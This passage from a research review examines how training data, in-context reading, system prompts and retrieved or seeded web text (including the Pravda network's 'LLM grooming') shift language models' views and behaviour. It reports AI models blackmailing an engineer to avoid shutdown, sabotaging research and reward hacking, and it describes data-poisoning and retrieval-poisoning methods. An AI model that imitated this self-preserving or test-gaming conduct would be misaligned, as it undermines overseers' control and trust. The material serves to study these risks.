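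Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports made all four main models broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on alignment documents did not consistently protect against it.

### The case that post-training matters more

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against their developers. Claude used it as one of the sources for the test questions. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which predates Tice and colleagues' results, the group argues that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, although the internet contains many more stories about other kinds of AI. The group expects developers to devote a growing share of training to reinforcement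 learning, where rewards for completing tasks could produce dangerous goals without any influence from fiction.

Anthropic trained one version of Claude on fake documents that described it as a habitual reward hacker, and another on documents that said it never reward hacked. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The first version was more likely to do this than the second. Later training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the difference, but training that taught only the format of answers did not.

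Tice and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of this argument, since differences from pretraining survived two million example conversations. But only about 150,000 of those conversations were safety examples, mostly about misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. The experiment does not show whether the differences would survive post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking, which is the kind the AI Futures Project's argument assumes.

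Results from comparison models that Tice and colleagues tested also support the sceptics. OLMo 2 7B, a similarly sized open model with its own post-training, chose the misaligned option on 3.7% of the held-out questions under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, compared with 7.1% for the alignment-added model, even though its training did not include the special documents. OLMo 2 differs in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but its result shows that a model can score low on this test without those documents.

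### Claude under another name

Anthropic has studied the same problem in larger models that act as agents. In tests it published in 2025, models read a company's emails and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this and how training could prevent it. They think the main cause was that safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In their view, when Claude was used as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in such a story would act.

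In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI with an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and only the AI's name varied: it was either Claude or another name chosen at random. The model misbehaved significantly more often under the other names, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. This would be expected if safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude and changed the model's expectations about other AIs less. The test does not show which texts created those expectations.

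### Stories and documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the expectations themselves. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories in which an AI acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. The stories did not concern blackmail or resemble the test scenarios. The model misbehaved significantly less often than a version trained without the stories. That version received no other text in their place, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the stories' content from the effect of extra training.

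A larger collection combined stories with machine-written articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, much as in model spec midtraining. Training on this collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Larger collections generally worked better, up to about 350 million tokens, but the smaller ones also differed somewhat in content.

The stories worked well, whereas fiction produced poor results in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic used larger models and wrote many of its stories to show the reasons behind a character's decisions. About 12,000 of them portrayed good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by factors of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered, since any stories about kind and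 ethical AI might have worked.

The researchers also checked whether models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled its contents better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that the knowledge carried over to behaviour. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so some of what a model learns about Claude may remain knowledge about a character rather than about itself.

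The benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues used training tasks designed to reduce harmful behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would survive training for unrelated abilities. That kind of training weakened compassion for animals in Seawell and colleagues' experiment.

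### Good actions with and without reasons

The clearest comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* is between example conversations produced with and without an added instruction. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios similar to their tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept only answers in which it refrained. They produced one set of answers normally and others with an instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and oppose deception, which they removed before training. The answers produced with an instruction were more likely to discuss the AI's values and explain its choice.

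| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour in three tests |
|---|---|
| None of these examples | 22% |
| Good actions, answers generated normally | 15% |
| Good actions, answers generated with the best instruction | About 3% |

The AI behaves well in both sets, so the good action alone cannot explain the 12-point difference. Results were similar when every set contained 8,000 examples. The instruction may have changed the tone as well as the reasoning, but the comparison is good evidence that what a text says about an action can matter more than the action it shows. Misbehaviour fell to about 1% with almost three times as much of the better data.

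A model that trains on near-copies of a test may learn only to pass that test. The researchers therefore wrote a different dataset in which a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a power grid engineer wants to let automated defences act against cyberattacks without waiting for human approval. Claude discusses the risks and ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

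Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, matching 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The model also did better on a broader safety assessment. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

### Whether science fiction was the source

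Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic was firmer in public, mainly blaming online writing in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

None of the experiments tested that claim. Good stories reduced blackmail, but they could have done so without reversing its original cause. A model might also have learned blackmail from crime novels and news about people, since the scenario gives it a threat, a secret and someone to pressure. Reinforcement learning that rewards success could have made it more willing to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues reject this last explanation partly because behaviour improved during their reinforcement learning runs, but those runs used tasks designed to make the model less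 harmful, not the tasks that teach it to code or solve problems.

Transformer quotes Anthropic's report that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own safety experiments, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of that experiment.

A developer could test the claim about fiction by pretraining two copies of a model, one on a corpus with stories about hostile AI removed and the other on a corpus with an equal amount of other fiction removed. The developer would then give both copies the same post-training and the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design, but their filter also removed research, news and company names, and their models were too small to act as agents.

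## Books and articles read during a task

A model can also read a book in its context, without being trained on it. Geng and colleagues tested whether reading political books changes the answers of six models released in 2025.

### Fourteen political texts

Each model first answered 51 questions about policies such as gun control, immigration and rent freezes, choosing between a statement of support and one of opposition. It then read up to 80,000 words of a political text and summarised the parts that best captured the text's spirit. Finally, it answered the questions again.

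The researchers classed seven of the fourteen texts as conservative and the other seven as progressive. The conservative texts included Russell Kirk's history of conservative thought, *The Conservative Mind*, and *Mandate for Leadership*, a policy programme from the American think tank the Heritage Foundation. The progressive texts included works by Karl Marx and the economist Amartya Sen.

On average, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0%. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, changed 12.2% and 6.7%. The results varied widely from text to text, as these six examples show.

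| Text | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mandate for Leadership* | 51.0% | 25.5% | 31.4% | 17.6% |
| *The Conservative Mind* (Kirk) | 47.1% | 41.2% | 21.5% | 33.3% |
| *The Prince* (Machiavelli) | 15.7% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| *Capital*, volume I (Marx) | 27.5% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls) | 15.7% | 13.7% | 2.0% | 13.7% |
| *Development as Freedom* (Sen) | 17.6% | 11.8% | 2.0% | 11.7% |

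One changed answer is about 2%, so GPT-5 changed 16 answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership* and only one after reading *Development as Freedom*. GPT-5's results for all fourteen texts average 10.4%, which does not match the 13.5% in the paper's main results.

Conservative texts changed more answers than progressive ones in all four of these models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the averages were 27.5% and 9.3%. Geng and colleagues think this is because the models' first answers were mostly progressive, which left conservative texts more to change.

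The researchers also varied the length of the reading, using two conservative and two progressive texts and giving the models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens. Longer reading generally changed more answers when the texts were conservative, but answers usually changed early or not at all when they were progressive.

### The missing control

Geng and colleagues report no condition in which the models read a neutral book of the same length, and none in which they answered the questions twice without reading anything in between. Their percentages therefore measure the total change after reading, some of which could come from the length of the context or from ordinary variation in the answers rather than from steering.

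GPT-5 changed 16 answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership*, but only one each after Sen, Rawls and Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. If a long context or a second round of questions were enough to change its answers, more of them should have changed after the other three books, so the 16 changes probably come mostly from the content of *Mandate for Leadership*. Grok 4's results are harder to interpret because it changed at least seven answers after every text. As much as half of its 27.2% average could be ordinary variation.

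*The Prince* can serve as a rough control because, although the researchers classed it as conservative, it is a sixteenth-century Italian handbook on power and contains little about American policy. *Mandate for Leadership* changed a larger share of answers than *The Prince* did in every model, by 35 percentage points for Grok 4, 20 for GPT-5, 16 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two texts also differ in period and style, so these differences are only approximate measures of steering.

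A second measure shows how far the answers moved. The models rated their agreement with each policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated

movement = s × (rating after − rating before)

where s is −1 if the first rating was above 50 and +1 if it was below. A model that falls from 80 to 30 has moved 50 points away from its first position. A model that rises from 80 to 90 scores −10, because it has become surer of that position.

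By this measure, Grok 4 moved an average of 56.3 points after *Mandate for Leadership*, which is far too much to come from close calls. But its average movement after each progressive text was between −1.0 and 1.2 points, even though it changed 14 of its 51 two-way answers after *Capital*. Those 14 answers may have been close calls, or *Capital* may have moved Grok left on every issue, so that the movement on questions where it began on the right cancelled out the movement on questions where it began on the left. The average is consistent with both explanations.

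Even the 56-point movement may not mean that the model changed its position. It had just written a summary that captured the spirit of a policy programme, and it may have kept answering as its authors would.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the passages about a policy caused the changes. For ten of the policies, they masked up to 200 of the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the policy. This had no consistent effect. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on these policies both with the full text and with 200 sentences masked. The researchers concluded that the changes come from a text's broader framing. However, a book of 80,000 words has roughly 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 leaves most of its argument in place. When Grok 4 read only the ten closest sentences, it still changed 76.7% of its answers, so a short extract can have nearly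 as much effect as a whole book.

### Web research and debate

In another condition, the models used an open-source research agent to find web pages about the same fourteen texts. This changed fewer answers than reading the texts did, with rates of 1.7% for GPT-5 and about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Geng and colleagues note that the agents mostly collected short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions. Web pages about a book may also criticise it, which would weaken its influence.

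Direct argument had a larger effect. In the debates, two models that disagreed about a question tried to convince each other. In a second version, only one model tried to persuade the other, using a single technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. Ten rounds of factual persuasion changed GPT-5's position in 72.7% of cases, compared with 54.7% for debates. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 27.2% and 24.9%. Stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversations grew longer.

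These figures do not show that argument is several times as powerful as reading. The debates concerned moral dilemmas and potentially harmful requests rather than policies, and the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed. Debate opponents also address the exact question, which most political books never mention.

### Choices of tools

The researchers also compared the models' tool choices before and after reading. In one task, the model approves or denies applications at a border checkpoint. In the published example, it denied entry to a French business traveller who lacked the required documents, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. An official with any political views might have done the same, so this choice is weak evidence of a political position.

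Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a quarter of its actions after reading, twice the rate at which it changed its stated positions. The share of changed actions varied little across the fourteen texts, from 23.1% to 33.3%, and was similar after web research. Most of these changes therefore probably reflect unstable behaviour rather than the books' politics. Grok 4's actions depended much more on the text. It changed 70.3% of them after reading Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative* and 10.3% after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*.

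### A text given as an instruction

Developers can also put a text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this with a 171-word statement of four contemplative principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. They tested it on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026.

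The models answered two surveys with and without the prompt. One measures basic beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or dangerous. The other covers 119 positions on subjects such as truth, morality and human nature. With the prompt, the models described the world as safer and more alive, and their answers changed on more than half of the 119 positions. They agreed more often that truth is relative, that nature is conscious and that all behaviour is determined. They agreed less often that humans have an innate inclination to evil or that achievement gives life its purpose.

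The researchers then sent the models 300 harmful requests about subjects such as biology and chemistry. Without the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe answers more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement, while the other five did so between 36% and 72% of the time. The contemplative prompt raised the share of safe answers sharply for those five, and it increased refusals of harmless requests only a little in a test of four of these models. A prompt that cast the model as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes also produced many more safe answers, but it made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

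The safety gain therefore comes from the less safe models in the group and is little evidence about the two newest. The experiment also lacked a neutral 171-word prompt for comparison. A related test shows why one is needed. The researchers let two copies of a model talk for 60 messages, then put the whole conversation in the context before the harmful requests. The share of safe answers rose most after conversations that had drifted into spiritual language. But with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers, so spiritual content may be unnecessary.

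The contemplative prompt also differs from the political books in being a system prompt, which post-training teaches models to follow. A model that agrees that truth is relative may therefore be doing what the developer asked, whereas a model that reads Kirk to summarise him has no instruction to agree with him. A researcher could test how much this matters by giving one copy of a model the 171 words as a system prompt and another copy the same words in a document to summarise.

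Models also differ in how far they follow such instructions. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) told three models to adopt utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, then gave them a 30-item questionnaire about moral values. GPT-4o's answers changed considerably, especially under utilitarianism, while Claude 3 Haiku's changed little.

### Retrieved state media

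For many users, a retrieval system chooses the text their model reads. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tested what happens when that text comes from state media, which also appears in training data. They collected 118 million articles from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. These range from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets under direct state control.

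The test used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. For example, a model had to say in Russian, Ukrainian and English which country Crimea belongs to. Before each answer, the retrieval system found the articles closest in meaning to the question. In one condition, it searched only the media of the country whose language the question used, so a question in Russian brought up articles from Russian outlets. In another, it searched the media of all the countries that claim the territory. The researchers compared both conditions with retrieval from Wikipedia and with no retrieval.

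Articles from one country's media shifted the answers toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments aim mainly at foreign readers. The researchers measured it by asking questions in the controlling country's language and in another claimant's language, then comparing how often the answers matched a reference based on Wikipedia. When given retrieved English articles, two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, matched the reference more than twice as often in one language as in the other.

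Li and colleagues cannot say why English articles had more influence. Governments may write more one-sidedly for foreign readers, or models may adopt claims more readily when they read them in English. State media can describe the same event in starkly different terms, as when Russian state media wrote in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia had annexed it.

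The models' answers agreed more across languages when the system searched all the claimants' media, which suggests that mixing opposing sources can reduce one-sided influence. However, the answers also matched the reference least often in this condition. Overall, state media lowered agreement with the reference in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. Retrieval from Wikipedia had a built-in advantage because the reference itself comes from Wikipedia.

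This experiment has better controls than the one with political books, because the models also answered the same questions with other retrieved text and with no retrieved text. But all four models date from 2024, and the researchers leave testing newer ones to future work.

### Answers that change for other reasons

The main doubt about all these results is that models often change their answers for trivial reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They then changed how each story was told or how they asked for the verdict, while keeping the conflict the same.

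| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Same story and question, asked again | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| Different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |

Small edits changed the verdicts no more than asking the same question again, but a change in point of view or question format altered more than a fifth of them, close to the 27.2% for Grok 4 after political reading. The comparison is loose because these models chose among five verdicts on everyday conflicts, not between two positions on a policy. Geng and colleagues kept the wording of their questions the same, but asked them the second time after a long text and a summary, which is also a change of format.

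Models also change their answers more when a question has no clear answer. In the Reddit experiment, changes to the stories altered 54.0% of verdicts that no one was at fault but 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other person. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku. The probability that Claude would choose a given action changed by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous dilemmas and 0.06 in clear ones. A text may therefore have a large effect on questions where a model has no settled answer and almost no effect on other questions.

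In the eight-model survey, Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated questions without any prompt, and the models gave a different answer 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A 13% change after reading a book could therefore be ordinary variation for one model and a sizable effect for another.

Random changes can look like a political shift. If a model gives 40 progressive and 11 conservative answers, and each has a 10% chance of switching sides when a researcher asks again, on average four answers will move right and about one will move left. That is a net shift of about three answers to the right without any persuasion, which could explain part of the rightward movement after conservative books.

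It cannot explain why progressive books moved answers to the left, as Geng and colleagues also report, or why GPT-5 changed 16 answers after reading one text and only one after reading a different text. Political books do seem to steer some models, but the average percentages overstate how much. A more exact estimate would require asking the questions several times without any reading, and also after a neutral book of the same length.

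### After the session

Persistent memory can carry some of a book's influence into later sessions, even after an application clears the book from the context. An assistant is unlikely to save the whole book in its notes, but it may save a summary, a conclusion or a plan based on it. An agent may also leave such text in a file that it or another agent opens later. The new session would then contain the book's position, perhaps with no record of its source.

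The reading experiments give mixed evidence on how much influence a short note could have. Web research produced mostly excerpts and summaries, and it changed only 1.7% of GPT-5's answers. But ten sentences from conservative texts changed most of Grok 4's answers on the ten selected policies. A note's influence may depend largely on the model and the note's content. For example, "The user is reading Kirk" includes none of Kirk's argument, but "rent control always fails" could affect advice on housing months later.

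*BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of 2,400 simulated histories totaling 68,160 sessions, provides some evidence on change over many sessions. Every model tested did worst on politics. However, the benchmark mainly examines whether models gradually shift their users' opinions, which is a different problem from a book changing a model's later answers.

To test the role of memory, a researcher could have one copy of an assistant read a political book and another read a neutral one. The researcher would then start new sessions with each copy's saved notes and ask both the same policy questions. Any difference between their average answers would mean that the reading still affected the assistant after the first session ended. If the difference disappeared once the researcher deleted the notes, the notes had caused it.

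## Texts published in order to influence models

Deliberate seeding means publishing text so that language models will take it in and repeat it. This purpose distinguishes it from ordinary propaganda that models happen to absorb. The political books and most of the state media in these experiments were written for people. The official articles that Waight and colleagues traced into training data, for example, were aimed at Chinese readers, and any effect on chatbots was probably a by-product. A seeded page may have almost no human readers. It may also fail to influence any model, so evidence of seeding does not show that it works.

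### Training crawls and live search

A page published to influence models may enter a future model's training data through a crawler, or a chatbot may find it in a web search while answering a question. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) calls manipulating search results "RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) poisoning".

Published text can reach a chatbot faster through search than through training. A February 2025 article from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, claimed that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. The video behind the story was staged. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about the story and had published the results by 6 March in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Four chatbots repeated the story as fact and cited the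 network, and one of them dated the article 20 February. A developer could not have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model in the two weeks between those dates, so the chatbots must have found the story through search.

Search results are also easier to correct. Once a developer blocks a site, the chatbot's next answer can no longer draw on it. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had answered badly, Bing stopped showing summaries for them (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). To weaken a claim that a model learned in training, the developer would have to train the model further.

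Blocking the Pravda network's sites has limits too, because the network keeps adding domains and copies its material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. A chatbot that can't open the network's sites may still find the same claim in the sources the network copied.

### The Pravda network

The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is not connected to the sites on the older Pravda.ru domain. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles a year.

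Very few people read the network's sites. Its main English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network probably publishes for models, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". The German edition also copies material in bulk. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that the edition had published over 800,000 articles in three years and took 80% of its sources from Telegram channels.

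A tiny readership is only indirect evidence of intent to influence models. The operators may instead want their pages to rank highly in ordinary search engines, or their sponsors may pay them by volume. Russian campaigns also tend to exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

Documents from another organisation give more direct evidence that Russian operators have planned such seeding. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays Bloomberg's reporting on 73 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. A project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and at least 100 edits a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents record plans and do not show that any chatbot's answers changed.

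### NewsGuard's audit and its critics

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to the ten chatbots in three ways. The "innocent" version was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" version was a question that assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" version was a prompt intended to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 answers, about 12%, linked to articles in which the network made false claims.

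A third of the prompts were therefore malign, and the headline figure combines all three kinds, so it does not measure how often someone with an honest question would get a false answer. But some failures came from other prompts. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise when asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). In April 2025 they put 13 neutral questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. While 8% cited the Pravda network, most of those did not endorse the claim, and only four answers used the network's pages to support one.

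The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist. If a chatbot searches for an event that no established newspaper has covered, the only matching pages may come from the people who invented it. The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
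| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Zelensky banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims from the network's own stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 |

Obscurity can explain at most part of the disagreement with NewsGuard. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five questions taken from NewsGuard's audit, the rate for those questions would have been 13%, well below the third that NewsGuard reported. Other differences must explain the rest. Alyukov and colleagues used no leading or malign prompts, and they counted only answers that confirmed a claim, whereas NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated it with a warning. They also tested fewer chatbots, and ran their tests after NewsGuard had published its refutations, which may have partly filled the data void.

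Most of the false answers in their study also had no visible link to the network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never cited a Pravda site. It may have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or guessed wrong. As Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix, each chatbot could choose whether to search the web, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that their results give little support to the LLM grooming theory, because successful grooming should have produced citations on all kinds of topics. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the network has changed chatbots in general, but a weaker one to the claim of seeding through search, because a seeded page should work best where it has no competition. A publisher can even create such a void by inventing an event. The researchers accept that a campaign could target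 voids but doubt that this one does, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Even if the network does not target voids, its pages can still fill them.

### Audits from 2026

The newest audits, like the earlier ones, give very different rates and use different questions. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each story, in English, and left out malign prompts. The chatbots refuted the stories about three quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines did, but the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links.

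One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. All six chatbots corrected the false premise. When an event is widely reported, live search enables a chatbot to reject a false claim about it that is only weeks old. But Claude's failed responses contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have misled Claude, or they may have been most common on topics where good sources were scarce.

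Demos, a British think tank, tested a narrower set of 50 claims, all from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation, which is under EU and US sanctions, is a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Demos questioned five models about the claims in English, French and German and collected 3,000 answers. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of the answers rejected the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning the user about the source.

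The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI has since retired, and Mistral Small 3.2, so the figures may not hold for the best current systems. Demos also found that 98% of the pages it audited from the outlet let AI crawlers extract their text without limits. That setting makes seeding possible but is weak evidence of it, because a publisher who only wants to appear in search results also has reason to admit crawlers. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the questions were leading and that the report does not prove the sites were rigged for AI.

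*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested two current models only on data voids. The researchers wrote questions about contested or false claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage, and collected 128 answers from each model.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
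|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Share of those that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Most answers that repeated a claim did not endorse it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. Asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian claim but added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from a plain yes to a statement that no evidence existed.

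GDI's 70% is compatible with NPR's test, in which chatbots refuted three quarters of the stories. GDI chose topics on which a search would find little except Russian claims, while NPR's stories had spread widely enough to attract fact-checkers. Neither set is a random sample of what people ask, so neither result measures the risk for an ordinary user.

GDI also ran one of the few direct comparisons, giving Claude the same questions with and without a list that excluded 191 sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, and the sample was too small to show an effect either way. The claims may have remained available on sites outside the list. The test shows why a citation is not enough to establish steering, since a chatbot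 may cite a page and still give the answer it would have given without it.

### Planting something in the weights

Search explains the clearest cases, but the fear of LLM grooming also concerns training. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many documents an attacker would need to plant a narrow behaviour in a model during training. They found that a roughly constant number, 250 according to Centrum.cz, was enough across model sizes, even though larger models were trained on more ordinary text, which dilutes the planted documents.

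The planted behaviour was a response to a rare trigger, so almost nothing else in the training data contradicts the association, and the model can learn it without changing its other answers. A political outlook, however, affects answers to many questions, and the training data already contains huge numbers of texts about them from every side. The result therefore does not mean that 250 essays could make a model favour Russia or oppose free elections.

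If the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 had 500 tokens each and all entered a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, they would make up about 0.03% of it. Removing duplicates would reduce that share, although it could be larger in a language with little text online. By comparison, politically slanted documents made up about 6% of the English sample that Ceron and colleagues took from Olmo 3's pretraining data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose training data excluded the network's domains.

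A false claim about an obscure event is more like a trigger, because few other texts mention the event. A few pages might be enough to teach a model such a claim, but the poisoning experiment did not test this. There is some evidence that training on published text can affect how models handle claims. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers about false stories.

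The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The models were tested without web search, according to gentic.news. Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Because the models differ in all their training, it is unclear from the ranking whether pages planted to influence models account for any of the gap.

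### Repeated claims and displayed values

The audits show that chatbots sometimes repeat false claims and cite seeded or sanctioned sites, most often on topics with little reliable coverage. They do not measure the values that chatbots display. A chatbot may wrongly report the capture of a village without any change in its views on the war, NATO or press freedom. The scripted news in Waight and colleagues' experiment did shift a model's answers about China in general, but the dose was far larger than the Pravda network could expect to deliver.

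A researcher could test the network's effect on a model's values by training one copy of the model on the network's articles and a control copy on independent reporting about the same events. The researcher could then ask both copies about matters that neither set covers, such as whether a government may close a critical newspaper, to see whether the articles had changed the first copy's values as well as teaching it false claims. Repeating the test with the articles diluted to a realistic share of the training data would show whether the effect could occur outside the laboratory.

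## Agents that can open restricted material

An agent that gathers information for a user may find text restricted by law, an owner or a developer. Some restrictions protect the public or an owner's secrets, while others only protect a government from criticism. The harm from opening a restricted text therefore depends on the kind of text.

### Who suffers when an agent opens it

| Material | Example | Who suffers if an agent opens it |
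|---|---|---|
| Hazardous technical knowledge | A method for making a virus spread more easily | The public, if the agent passes the method on or uses it |
| Extremist propaganda | A terrorist's manifesto | The public, if the agent spreads its message or acts on it |
| Content that is illegal to possess | Images of child sexual abuse | The children in the images, and the user, who may now hold an illegal copy |
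| Confidential or paywalled files | A health agency's internal files | The owner, and anyone the files describe |
| Books banned for their politics | A dissident's memoir | Nobody, unless the state punishes the user |

Hazardous knowledge and propaganda do damage only through what an agent does after reading them, so its abilities matter as much as what it reads. In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code on its own virtual computer. According to Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk*, it was the first product that OpenAI rated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Confidential files and illegal images, however, do harm as soon as an agent opens or copies them. A ban on a political book may itself be wrong, and an agent that obeyed every restriction would help enforce it.

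Some texts belong to several categories. Suppose a historian asks an agent to read forty terrorist manifestos and work out which earlier writers they borrow from. The manifestos are propaganda, a few may contain instructions for making weapons, and some countries make it an offence to possess certain terrorist publications. But the historian has a legitimate purpose and needs the exact wording, because an encyclopedia's summary won't show who copied whom.

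### The argument for danger

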